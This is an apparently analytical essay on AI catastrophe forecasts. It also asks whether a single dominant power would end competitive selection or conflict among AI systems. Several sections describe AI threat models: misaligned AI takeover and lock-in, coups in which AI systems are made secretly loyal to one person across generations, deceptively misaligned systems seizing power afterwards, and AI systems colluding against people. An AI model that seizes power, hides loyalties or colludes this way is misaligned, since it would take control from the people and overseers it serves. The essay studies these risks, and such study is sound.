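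The sample was also too small to distinguish a weak negative correlation from none. With 75 respondents, a measured correlation of −0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to +0.03. A survey would need nearly 200 respondents to have a good chance of telling −0.2 from zero. Far fewer than that answered, and perhaps far fewer worked on these questions full-time in 2020.

Even exact correlations between shares couldn't show whether the same people rate both risks high. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance and another gives it 80%, and both assign a fifth of that probability to sudden takeover and a fifth to gradual disempowerment. Their shares are identical, but the first gives each danger a 1% chance and the second gives each 16%, so the forecaster who rates one danger higher also rates the other higher.

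### Forecasters who show their working

Individual forecasters sometimes publish a breakdown. In 2023, Christiano estimated what would happen within about ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, collects the numbers:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
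| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones that do | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| People irreversibly damage the future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The items can be added because Christiano defined them so that no future falls under two of them. Adding his 20% estimate that most people die to the 46% would count some futures twice, because the 20% consists of the 9% above and 11 points already in the takeover figures.

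Christiano's figure for AI takeover is 22%, which includes takeovers by many systems as well as by one. Gradual disempowerment has no row of its own but would probably belong in the last 15%, for which he gives the examples of people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Part of the 7% might count too, if people had already lost control to the systems that built the smarter ones. In either case he rates it well below 50%, at least for the first decade. He treats these figures as rough guesses that change from day to day, so the difference between 15% and 22% means little.

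David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, is much more pessimistic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, however it happens. Most of the interview is about losing control gradually, but his estimate doesn't separate gradual loss of control from sudden takeover. If he gave takeover 30%, gradual disempowerment could have at most 40% to 50%, provided he counts each future under only one of the two risks.

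The clearest example of someone who rates gradual disempowerment high alongside the other dangers is probably still Critch, with his "additional 50%".

### Recent surveys have merged the two

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected separate probabilities of a sudden takeover and of gradual disempowerment from the same people. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Someone who expects a sudden takeover and someone who expects gradual disempowerment could both have answered 70%.

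AI Impacts, a research group, has also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment in its large surveys of machine-learning researchers. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in one and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts work, replies that it is important to know whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern at all. Both points are reasonable, since a question without a mechanism can measure how worried people are without showing what worries them.

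Most AI researchers may not be thinking about either scenario. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, nearly 4,000 researchers described their concerns in their own words, and most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI. Forecasters who rate both risks high are therefore likely to be a small and unusual group, and each explanation below could be true of some of them.

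### An average can describe nobody

Suppose half the experts in a group give sudden takeover a 70% chance and gradual disempowerment 5%, and the other half give the reverse. The group's average is 37.5% for each risk. A newspaper could then report that experts rate both risks high, although each expert rates only one of them high.

Something like this happened in 2020, when respondents disagreed strongly but the medians for the five named scenarios were similar. The medians can also mislead when added together. No scenario had a median above 12.5%, so the medians of the three scenarios about misaligned AI add up to at most 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50%. People who gave one of them a low figure often gave another a high one, which the separate medians don't show.

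Part of the disagreement may come from people's jobs. Astral Codex Ten notes that respondents in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried slightly more about problems with training AI. The gap was perhaps 10% against 15%. This could reflect expertise, or people may find the problem they work on most vivid. Jobs can't explain why one person would rate both dangers high, unless that person worked on both.

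### Honest answers to different questions

A forecaster may give gradual disempowerment a 60% probability on the assumption that no takeover happens first. The same forecaster can consistently give takeover a high probability too, because the 60% applies only to cases without an earlier takeover. Kulveit and colleagues encourage this conditional approach by asking what would happen even if AI systems did what their owners wanted.

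There is good evidence that conditions like this strongly affect people's estimates. The respondents in 2020 gave a median of about 5% for an AI catastrophe in the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. Someone who heard only the 50% would think him far more pessimistic than he was. The meaning of a 60% forecast for one danger therefore depends on what the forecaster assumed about prevention and about the other danger.

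Definitions can also cause double counting. Clarke and colleagues wrote exclusions into their questions to keep the scenarios separate, but they acknowledged problems with mutual exclusivity, and Clarke said in 2023 that the scenarios overlapped. Their definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was also so broad that it technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that an AI system would have prevented if anyone had built it. The researchers intended to include such cases but said they should have made this clear to respondents.

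Participants in the 2026 summit didn't agree on what disempowerment meant. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences, after careful reflection, still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad, and a third asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. A forecaster with a broad definition can give gradual disempowerment 80% without expecting anything that Kulveit and colleagues would call a catastrophe. They could also consistently give a takeover 50%, because many futures contain both under that definition.

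Many forecasters whose two probabilities look too high together are probably giving conditional answers or using loose definitions, which are common in ordinary conversation and require no unusual beliefs. But nobody has tested this by asking such forecasters what they meant.

### Several possible worlds, and one shared premise

A forecaster may also rate both risks high because she is unsure whether one project will gain a long lead or several will stay close together. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely. With a long lead, she gives sudden takeover 70% and gradual disempowerment 5%. With close competition, she gives them 5% and 70%. Her overall probability is 37.5% for each, which adds up to 75% without contradiction. If the leading company's closest rival collapses, a forecaster who reasons this way should raise her probability of sudden takeover and lower her probability of gradual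 disempowerment.

Other news, such as strong evidence that AI will soon do nearly all human work, should move both estimates in the same direction. If forecasters disagree about whether AI will soon do that work, those who think it will would tend to rate both risks higher, even if everyone agreed that the two risks exclude each other. This disagreement could also explain why two forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 80% but divided it between the two risks in the same proportions.

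The only recent figure on this is a weak correlation. Among people at the 2026 summit, the correlation between the year they expected AI to be able to do most jobs and how likely they thought extinction or disempowerment was came to −0.25. Those who expected such AI earlier tended to be more worried, but the date accounted for only about 6% of the variation in worry. With 59 respondents, the true correlation could be close to zero. However, the organisers invited people who already took existential risk seriously, and most of them expected such AI before 2036. The correlation might be much stronger in a group that included people who never expect it.

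### A general factor of doom

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, proposes a less flattering explanation. He draws on a survey of climate experts about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to cool the planet). Experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering than their colleagues. Heninger would have expected the opposite, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more interested in another one.

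Heninger guesses that these experts didn't consider the questions separately, and that every answer expressed their general feeling about how bad climate change would be. In the same way, a forecaster who feels that AI will go badly could give a high probability to sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment and any other disaster on the list, without working out how they fit together. Heninger compares this to the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person makes people think well of everything else about them.

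A more charitable reading of the climate result is that the same beliefs lead experts to expect severe damage and to oppose geoengineering. They may think that the climate is easily disturbed, and that governments unable to cut emissions would also mismanage a scheme to dim the sun. Likewise, someone with a low opinion of human institutions could expect them to fail against both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control.

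Heninger suggests telling these readings apart by asking several questions that all concern doom but have no obvious connection. For climate change, he would ask how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming, and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. For AI, he lists nine questions, including how soon someone will develop human-level AI, how hard it is to make AI systems accept correction, and how hard it is to design good rules for AI research. Someone who considered each question separately could reasonably be gloomy about some and cheerful about others. If nearly everyone is gloomy about all nine or cheerful about all nine, their answers probably come largely from a general feeling.

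He admits that he had no good evidence for his impression that the answers were correlated. When he checked a few pairs of questions from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the answers didn't look correlated. But those respondents were machine-learning researchers, and he wasn't sure whether they had detailed models of the future or no model at all.

Kokotajlo replied that some of these beliefs ought to be correlated, and that he was surprised they weren't more so. If human-level AI arrives soon and then improves quickly, people have less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, so a forecaster who expects both should also be more worried. But early arrival and fast improvement don't always go together. Slow improvement can bring human-level AI forward, because weaker systems speed up the research, but if AI is hard to build, it will probably arrive late and improve slowly.

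Another commenter thought this explained only some of the pattern. The belief that the world could stumble into very powerful AI with little warning supports pessimistic answers about takeoff, alignment and coordination. It doesn't explain why the same people think that small disasters won't change anyone's behaviour, that someone will build the technology despite serious efforts to stop them, that weaker AI hardly matters, and that computing power will keep getting cheaper on trend. Kokotajlo largely agreed that these four views should be only mildly related to the rest and that somebody should test how strong the relationship is.

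One of the four, the view that weaker AI hardly matters, is particularly relevant to these two dangers. If it is true, ordinary AI systems won't slowly displace people from the economy and the state before something much more powerful arrives, so someone who holds it has a reason to rate sudden takeover high and gradual disempowerment low. If such a person rates both high, a general factor of doom becomes a more likely explanation.

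### Two camps among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing whether such beliefs go together, although its survey didn't cover the two scenarios. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field looked for statements that people tended to accept or reject together.

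The survey respondents fell into two clusters. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two groups also differ in what they have read. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

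This is weak evidence for a general factor of doom. The beliefs within each cluster support one another logically, since a tool without goals would be easier to switch off and less likely to cause a disaster. The links can also be weak, because Field connected two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In addition, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale from optimism to pessimism.

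The clusters might still come from social circles. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work, and people who learn about AI risk together may adopt several beliefs at once, including a fear of both dangers. Field also gave respondents short texts to read, from a warning by a leading AI researcher to an ordinary magazine article, and none of the texts changed opinions much. That is consistent with people having stable worldviews, but a single short text might not change a well-reasoned opinion either.

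His clusters matter most for sudden takeover, because they concern whether AI systems will resist people. Gradual disempowerment is compatible with the tool view, because it can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This respondent seems to see the two dangers as alternatives and to take only the slow one seriously.

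### Questions that would separate the explanations

A better survey would first ask people to rate each danger separately, in whatever way they normally would. It would then ask more precise questions and compare the answers.

| Question | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Divide 100% between takeover by one AI system, takeover by several, gradual disempowerment without a takeover, another catastrophe, and no catastrophe. | Both ratings fall sharply: the original answers were conditional, or the definitions overlapped. |
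| How likely is gradual disempowerment if no takeover ever happens? | The figure matches the original rating: the person had been setting takeover aside. |
| By 2035 people have lost most of their influence but could still regain it, and in 2040 an AI system seizes power. Which danger is this? | People answer "both": their definitions overlap. |
| How would your ratings change if one project were two years ahead? What if the leaders were within weeks of one another? | The ratings move in opposite directions: the person is unsure which world to expect. Neither moves much: general pessimism. |
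| Assume that AI can do nearly all human work by 2050. How likely is each danger now? | People who disagreed before now give similar figures: they had disagreed about capability. |
| How many people would a 50-centimetre rise in sea level displace? | High figures go with high ratings for both AI dangers: general pessimism. |

The researchers would have to publish each person's answers, with names removed, because you can't tell from averages and medians whether anyone holds the average view. They should also let people leave answers blank, since someone who has never thought about gradual disempowerment will otherwise guess, and the easiest basis for a guess is a general feeling about AI.

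Field's respondents who see AI as a controllable tool may be the most informative. They have a good reason to rate sudden takeover low but no particular reason to do the same for gradual disempowerment. If many of them rate only gradual disempowerment high, forecasters are distinguishing between the mechanisms. If they rate both risks low while people in the other camp rate both high, the general factor of doom would deserve much more weight than Heninger's evidence suggests.

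## Does a single dominant power end competitive selection?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on competition, because firms and countries that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. If one power dominated the world, nobody could outgrow it, so this pressure might disappear. Bostrom calls such a power a singleton and counts this among its advantages. He sees no firm reason to think evolution always pushes in a good direction, and in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) he warned that unrestrained competition could leave a future with hardly any happiness, humour or conscious experience. A singleton could prevent that by changing which traits succeed.

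Whether a single dominant power would end competitive selection depends on who or what runs it and on the interactions among its parts, which might include billions of AI systems.

### What selection needs

Natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all of them. Systems differ. New versions resemble earlier ones, even when a company trains them from scratch, because it reuses designs and data that worked. And some versions spread more widely than others. If one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught, the second system has more options. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it, even if nobody wants an unscrupulous system.

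The Price equation, which describes how a trait changes from one generation to the next, contains no term for genes or organisms:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the change in the trait during copying. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures errors and other changes during copying. Suppose 10 of 100 systems have come to seek extra computing power. In each round they leave an average of 1.2 copies each, while the others leave one. After one round they make up 11.8% of the population, and after twelve rounds about half.

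A singleton can end selection among its systems by making them all identical or by copying each one the same number of times. It could also copy loyal systems more often, so that selection favours loyalty. It would still need to watch for copying errors, which can accumulate even without competition.

A large market share isn't enough to end competitive selection. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove from its computers, and some websites required it, but Chrome overtook it because Microsoft couldn't stop other companies from making browsers. Hendrycks imagines a laboratory that sells a human-level system so cheaply that nobody bothers to build another, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI system. In this story, the outcome is good only because the researchers are trustworthy and power doesn't corrupt them. He considers the story highly improbable and expects many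 different systems to spread gradually, though he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop selection.

### Selection among the parts

A singleton may have reason to keep its parts varied. Hendrycks gives three reasons to expect variety among AI systems: specialists do better work, a mixed population is less likely to fail all at once, and groups of different systems make better decisions than one system alone. These reasons apply just as well inside a single power. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

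Variety among a singleton's parts becomes a problem when the parts compete for resources. Suppose a singleton has a thousand departments and gives more computing power to those that report the best results. A department that exaggerates will grow, and its methods will spread to new departments. This is ordinary selection, although the singleton, unlike a firm in a market, sets the rules and can change them once it notices the exaggeration.

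Copying errors look easier to control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction could preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals for millions or billions of years, with copies in many places so that no local accident destroys them all. But the systems that act on those goals have to keep learning about the world. People seem to store their values as a mix of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change what they want. If AI systems are similar, they could drift from their original goals even with a perfect record of them.

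For important decisions, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original system, which has not drifted, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate or vote. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of a drifted judgement, the majority of eleven copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting works much less well if the same new fact pushes every copy in the same direction. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such facts, and in the extreme case stop philosophy or technological progress, although stopping progress too early could leave it stuck on Earth when the planet becomes uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

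Distance makes this harder, because a message to a settlement 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a central authority can't correct mistakes there soon enough to be useful. It would have to send the checking systems along with the settlers and hope that they kept one another loyal, or else forbid anyone to leave. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises a different possibility, that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever holds them at the start can keep them indefinitely. Conquest would then change very little even if the stars were divided among a thousand powers, so a singleton may not be the only way to end selection between powers.

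### Copies that replace one another

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examines how a group of copied minds might stay loyal. These minds are emulations, software models of particular human brains that could do almost any job a person can. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

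Suppose an emulated accountant works best at nine in the morning after sleeping well. Her employer saves her state at that moment, starts a copy whenever a task arrives, and deletes the copy when the task is done. This might multiply her output severalfold, but only if the copies don't try to escape. Regular deletion also prevents drift, because no copy lasts long enough for experience to change its values. The same saved states could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy for every other resident.

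Shulman expects competition to favour such groups. Emulations are cheap to copy, so in an unregulated market their wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running them, and even a modest advantage in productivity lets a superorganism outbid everyone else for computers. Selection would therefore help to build the kind of power that could end it. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could also form a singleton by treaty. Each would supply copies for joint inspection teams, which would send only short public messages and be reset regularly to a saved state, so that neither side could use what its inspectors learned to plan an attack. But by the time a singleton formed, competition might already have produced minds with values that people today would find worthless, and the singleton would preserve them.

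In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Hanson replies that loyalty usually works on a small scale and weakens on larger ones. An animal's brain is more unified than its species, and a firm is more unified than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. Resetting copies also throws away what they have learned. If one copy has spent a year designing bridges and another a year on tax law, there may be no easy way to merge them, and a single copy that does both may be worse at each. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply, since an emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can't pay to keep running. He concludes that groups with shared values might become somewhat larger than today's, but he sees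 no reason to expect one to cover the world.

His point about waste is strongest while there are still rivals, because a superorganism that keeps discarding knowledge may lose to one that learns. A power that already dominates everyone would waste just as much, but nobody could overtake it. So his reply is a stronger argument against a singleton forming this way than against one lasting. Keeping the experienced specialists and using the reset copies only to judge important decisions, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would also waste less.

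### If a misaligned AI wins

If a single misaligned AI takes over the world, its goals determine what happens, rather than competitive selection. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI could stay dominant for at least millions of years if nobody could challenge it economically or militarily at the start. They see few outside threats that it couldn't handle, besides an encounter with aliens or running out of usable resources. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that the institution's builders have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend.

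A misaligned AI exists because somebody failed to give it the goals they intended. To keep its own goals, it would have to solve the same problem for its copies and successors, unless it ran only unchanged copies and learned very little. If it failed, its goals might drift, or it might split into competing factions. Neither would help people much, since they would have no more influence over the new goals than over the old ones.

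A single dominant AI removes the pressure on firms and governments to give up human interests in order to keep up with competitors. People gain nothing from this, because the AI has no use for those interests either, and they lose the possibility that a rival with better aims will outgrow it. They are clearly worse off, even though the AI's dominance might end selection.

### If a few people win

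Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this limit. A head of state might replace soldiers with systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company might tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and the army would eventually buy some of these systems. Or a few officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons and plan a coup. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

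The secret loyalty depends on inheritance, which also lets unwanted traits spread. In this case someone adds the trait on purpose, and every generation of AI systems helps preserve it.

A coup in one country doesn't create a singleton. Other states could still prevent the new ruler from making the regime permanent, and competition between states would continue. Davidson and colleagues think that a country far ahead in AI might go on to dominate the rest, which would extend its ruler's power over them too. That depends on the country keeping its lead. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about a powerful model from the company Anthropic, argues that rival laboratories will soon match the model and open models eventually will too, so smaller groups could cause serious disruption at a critical moment. If so, seizing power might become easier and holding it harder, because the next plotters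 would have the same tools.

If the ruler does come to dominate the world, one person's wishes replace selection. Finnveden and colleagues list what has made regimes unstable in the past: foreign intervention, rebellion, ageing and death, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. A ruler with an obedient AI army and no foreign rivals has little to fear from intervention or rebellion. Death matters less if AI systems keep acting on the ruler's wishes, or if an emulation of the ruler can answer questions about them. The ruler could even replace the closest allies, who are often best placed to organise a coup. Five rulers would be less stable than one, because each might build a private force against the others, and selection would then continue among them and their machines.

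The AI systems might also have goals of their own. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup could succeed at first and then end when deceptively misaligned systems took power themselves. A reader of the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for the AI systems to take power. The reader also sees some good news in a coup that succeeds, since the systems would have had a chance to keep power and handed it back.

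A lasting coup removes competition between states and the need to keep supporters happy, but it leaves everyone else dependent on the character of one or a few people. Most of humanity would be disempowered even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, and this could happen in a day.

### If a world government forms

A world government could form by treaty, without a coup, and could keep elections and courts. Its main advantage is that it could be careful without losing ground to a foreign power. For example, it could require a person to approve every important decision, even if that slowed economic growth. Today, any country that did this would risk being overtaken.

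Competition would continue inside a single dominant power. Suppose one agency lets AI systems decide its cases and clears ten times as many as another agency that still uses human judges. If budgets follow the number of cases cleared, the automated agency grows and the other shrinks. The legislature could change how it awards budgets, but its members would have to want to, and they also compete for seats. A party that campaigns with more persuasive AI systems may win more of them.

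A world government that banned open rivalry might only hide it. According to *The past and future of good and evil*, early human groups developed norms against threats, boasting and forming factions, which helped to limit violent competition, but people have continued to compete for power in secret, often by evading those norms. Officials in a world government might do the same, and those who concealed it best would be the most successful.

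A government that controls AI police and soldiers might also refuse to leave office. If elections are held every five years and each has a 2% chance of bringing in a government that does this, the chance of it happening within a century is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The 2% is invented, but any constant risk adds up in the same way, and a single failure could be permanent. Elections would protect people less if officials came to depend on AI staff whose work they couldn't check, and a world government has no special protection against that.

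A world government removes the pressure from abroad to automate, but it also gives up the help that other countries might provide if something went wrong.

### Two checks on a government

Bostrom describes how the existence of other states can help when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic policy. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it anyway, and a more successful country can serve as a model for reformers. None of this is possible if the badly run state governs the whole world, although a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

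The other check is the government's need for its own people, the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose a government lets its schools and hospitals decay. If it depends on human workers and has foreign rivals, its revenue falls, its army weakens and its best engineers leave. If machines do the work, revenue holds up, as in a state funded by oil, but rivals may still attract its citizens or put pressure on it. If it has no rivals but still needs workers, the neglect still harms it, but more slowly. A government with neither rivals nor a need for workers could let its schools and hospitals decay indefinitely without harming itself.

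Rivals are a fairly weak check on a government. North Korea has been much poorer than South Korea for about half a century, and its government has survived. Rivalry also pushes governments to replace people with AI, so ending it does some good. But a government without rivals may still want AI officials because they never object. Disempowerment could therefore continue under a singleton, with less to interrupt it.

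### Do good values need protection from competition?

All of this assumes that unrestrained competition is bad enough to be worth preventing. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose in the long run even if AI systems were perfectly loyal. He accepts that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but thinks human values might. People with loyal AI systems might not need any skill the economy rewards, just as parents who hire a guard for their children don't need to be good at fighting.

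Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks Scott Alexander's classic essay on destructive competition, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), doesn't separate clearly enough. One arises in an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to make an agreement. A race to colonise space that wastes much of what it reaches is similar. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people avoid many such races, and two powers could do this by treaty without one ruling the other.

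Agreements don't help with the other problem, in which some agents have an advantage because of what they value. Normally someone with good values can copy a ruthless competitor's strategy and use the resources gained for better ends. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip machine wouldn't do that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, so unlike a locust, it would have a reason to agree to a limit. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, or spend resources on keeping their own values from drifting.

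The usual remedy is to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith finds this frightening because it means suppressing new kinds of agent before they have done anything, and he doubts that it's entirely possible. An agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values it only as a means, so a singleton would also have to look for locusts among its own departments.

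Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of mind. Their world could be varied and always changing, a little like nature, or it could contain an enormous amount of suffering. A world locked down to prevent such a world could be totalitarian or merely stagnant. He tentatively concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of protection from competition, at least from locust-like values, despite these risks.

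The protection might be fairly narrow. One member of his audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. This resembles Bostrom's machine singleton, which enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. Even this arrangement would need enough surveillance to find a locust before it grew.

One reader of the transcript thought the danger smaller than Carlsmith did. The reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. If a singleton could prevent all of that loss but might itself turn out badly and lose everything, it would be worth having only if the chance of its turning out badly were below 20%.

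## Does a single dominant power end conflict between AI systems?

A single dominant power, or singleton, would rule out war between great powers almost by definition, because it would have no equal to fight. The value of this depends on whether powerful AI systems, or the states that run them, would otherwise fight. It isn't obvious that they would, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. Ending war would also not necessarily end competitive selection, or vice versa, since competitors can outgrow each other without fighting.

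### Why rational rivals fight

Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the puzzle of why wars happen with two sides that have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Each side can expect $30 from fighting (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30.

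Suppose one side would win a war with probability p, and that it would lose a and its opponent b by fighting, as shares of what is at stake. Both sides would then rather accept any deal that gives the first side between p − a and p + b than fight. This bargaining range is a + b wide. It exists whenever war causes losses and neither side likes to gamble, so an explanation of war has to show why rivals miss a deal that both would prefer.

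Private information is one reason wars happen. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to win a war over a stake worth 1, and that war would do 0.1 of damage to A. It would do either 0.05 or 0.35 of damage to B, and A thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.55 of the stake, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.8, B gives in when its damage would be high and fights when it would be low, so A gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6 on average. A therefore does better with the bigger demand, although it leads to war half the time. B could say that its damage would be low, but it would say the same if its damage would be high. Fearon proves that in a simple game of this kind, talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

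His historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how good its army had become, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

The other main reason rivals fight is that they may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Suppose the stake is worth 1, whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Striking first is then worth 0.6 to either side, and no division of the stake gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this often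 causes war by itself. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other disputes more dangerous.

He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but rivals can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, so it again depends on commitment.

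### When the rivals are AI systems

Clifton (2020) applied this kind of analysis to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The aim of the research agenda is to find technical and political ways to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to reshape civilisation, drawing on game theory, international relations, machine learning and other fields. One concern is extortion, in which a system might threaten to destroy something its opponent cares about and then carry out the threat.

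*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) covers a wider set of problems among AI systems. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals fail to act together. In conflict, systems with different goals harm each other. In collusion, systems cooperate when people would want them to compete. The paper also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group behaving like an agent in its own right), and multi-agent security. Information asymmetries correspond closely to one of Fearon's two main mechanisms, and commitment and trust to the other.

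One case study concerns algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market, where the worry is that competing stations' pricing software will keep prices high instead of undercutting. The programs would then avoid conflict with each other while drivers paid more. Pricing software is very different from a superintelligence bargaining over its survival, so the case gives little evidence about whether advanced systems would fight. It does show why a low level of conflict between machines isn't always good for people.

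The argument that very intelligent systems would be too clever to fight is probably right about some wars. Fearon doesn't know of a single clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because an opponent stood firm. If private information were the main problem, that should have happened often. He suspects that many disagreements about relative strength come from the limits of human reasoning, and better reasoners might avoid those disagreements.

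But intelligence doesn't solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's version, two sides can end up at war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

AI may also make private information harder to deal with. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, points out that satellites can count an enemy's equipment and help to estimate the capacity of its data centres, but can't show which algorithms run inside them. The problem gets worse if developers keep their best models private for longer. A few spies in the leading project would help. Openness might help too, though a country that learned how far ahead its rival was could become more frightened.

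### The war that a singleton would end

A rival that expects to fall behind has the clearest reason to fight. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 10% chance once the other side finishes its next generation of AI. War at either date would do each side damage worth a tenth of the stake.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. If it waits, the rising side will have a 90% chance of winning a war and can expect 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, from fighting. The rising side won't then accept less than 0.8, so the declining side can get at most 0.2, and perhaps nothing.

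| | Declining side | Rising side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wait and settle later | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 |
| Divide the stake 40–60 for good | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both sides prefer the outcome in the last row to war. The rising side would willingly promise it, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger, so the declining side attacks. Neither side has misjudged anything. The declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

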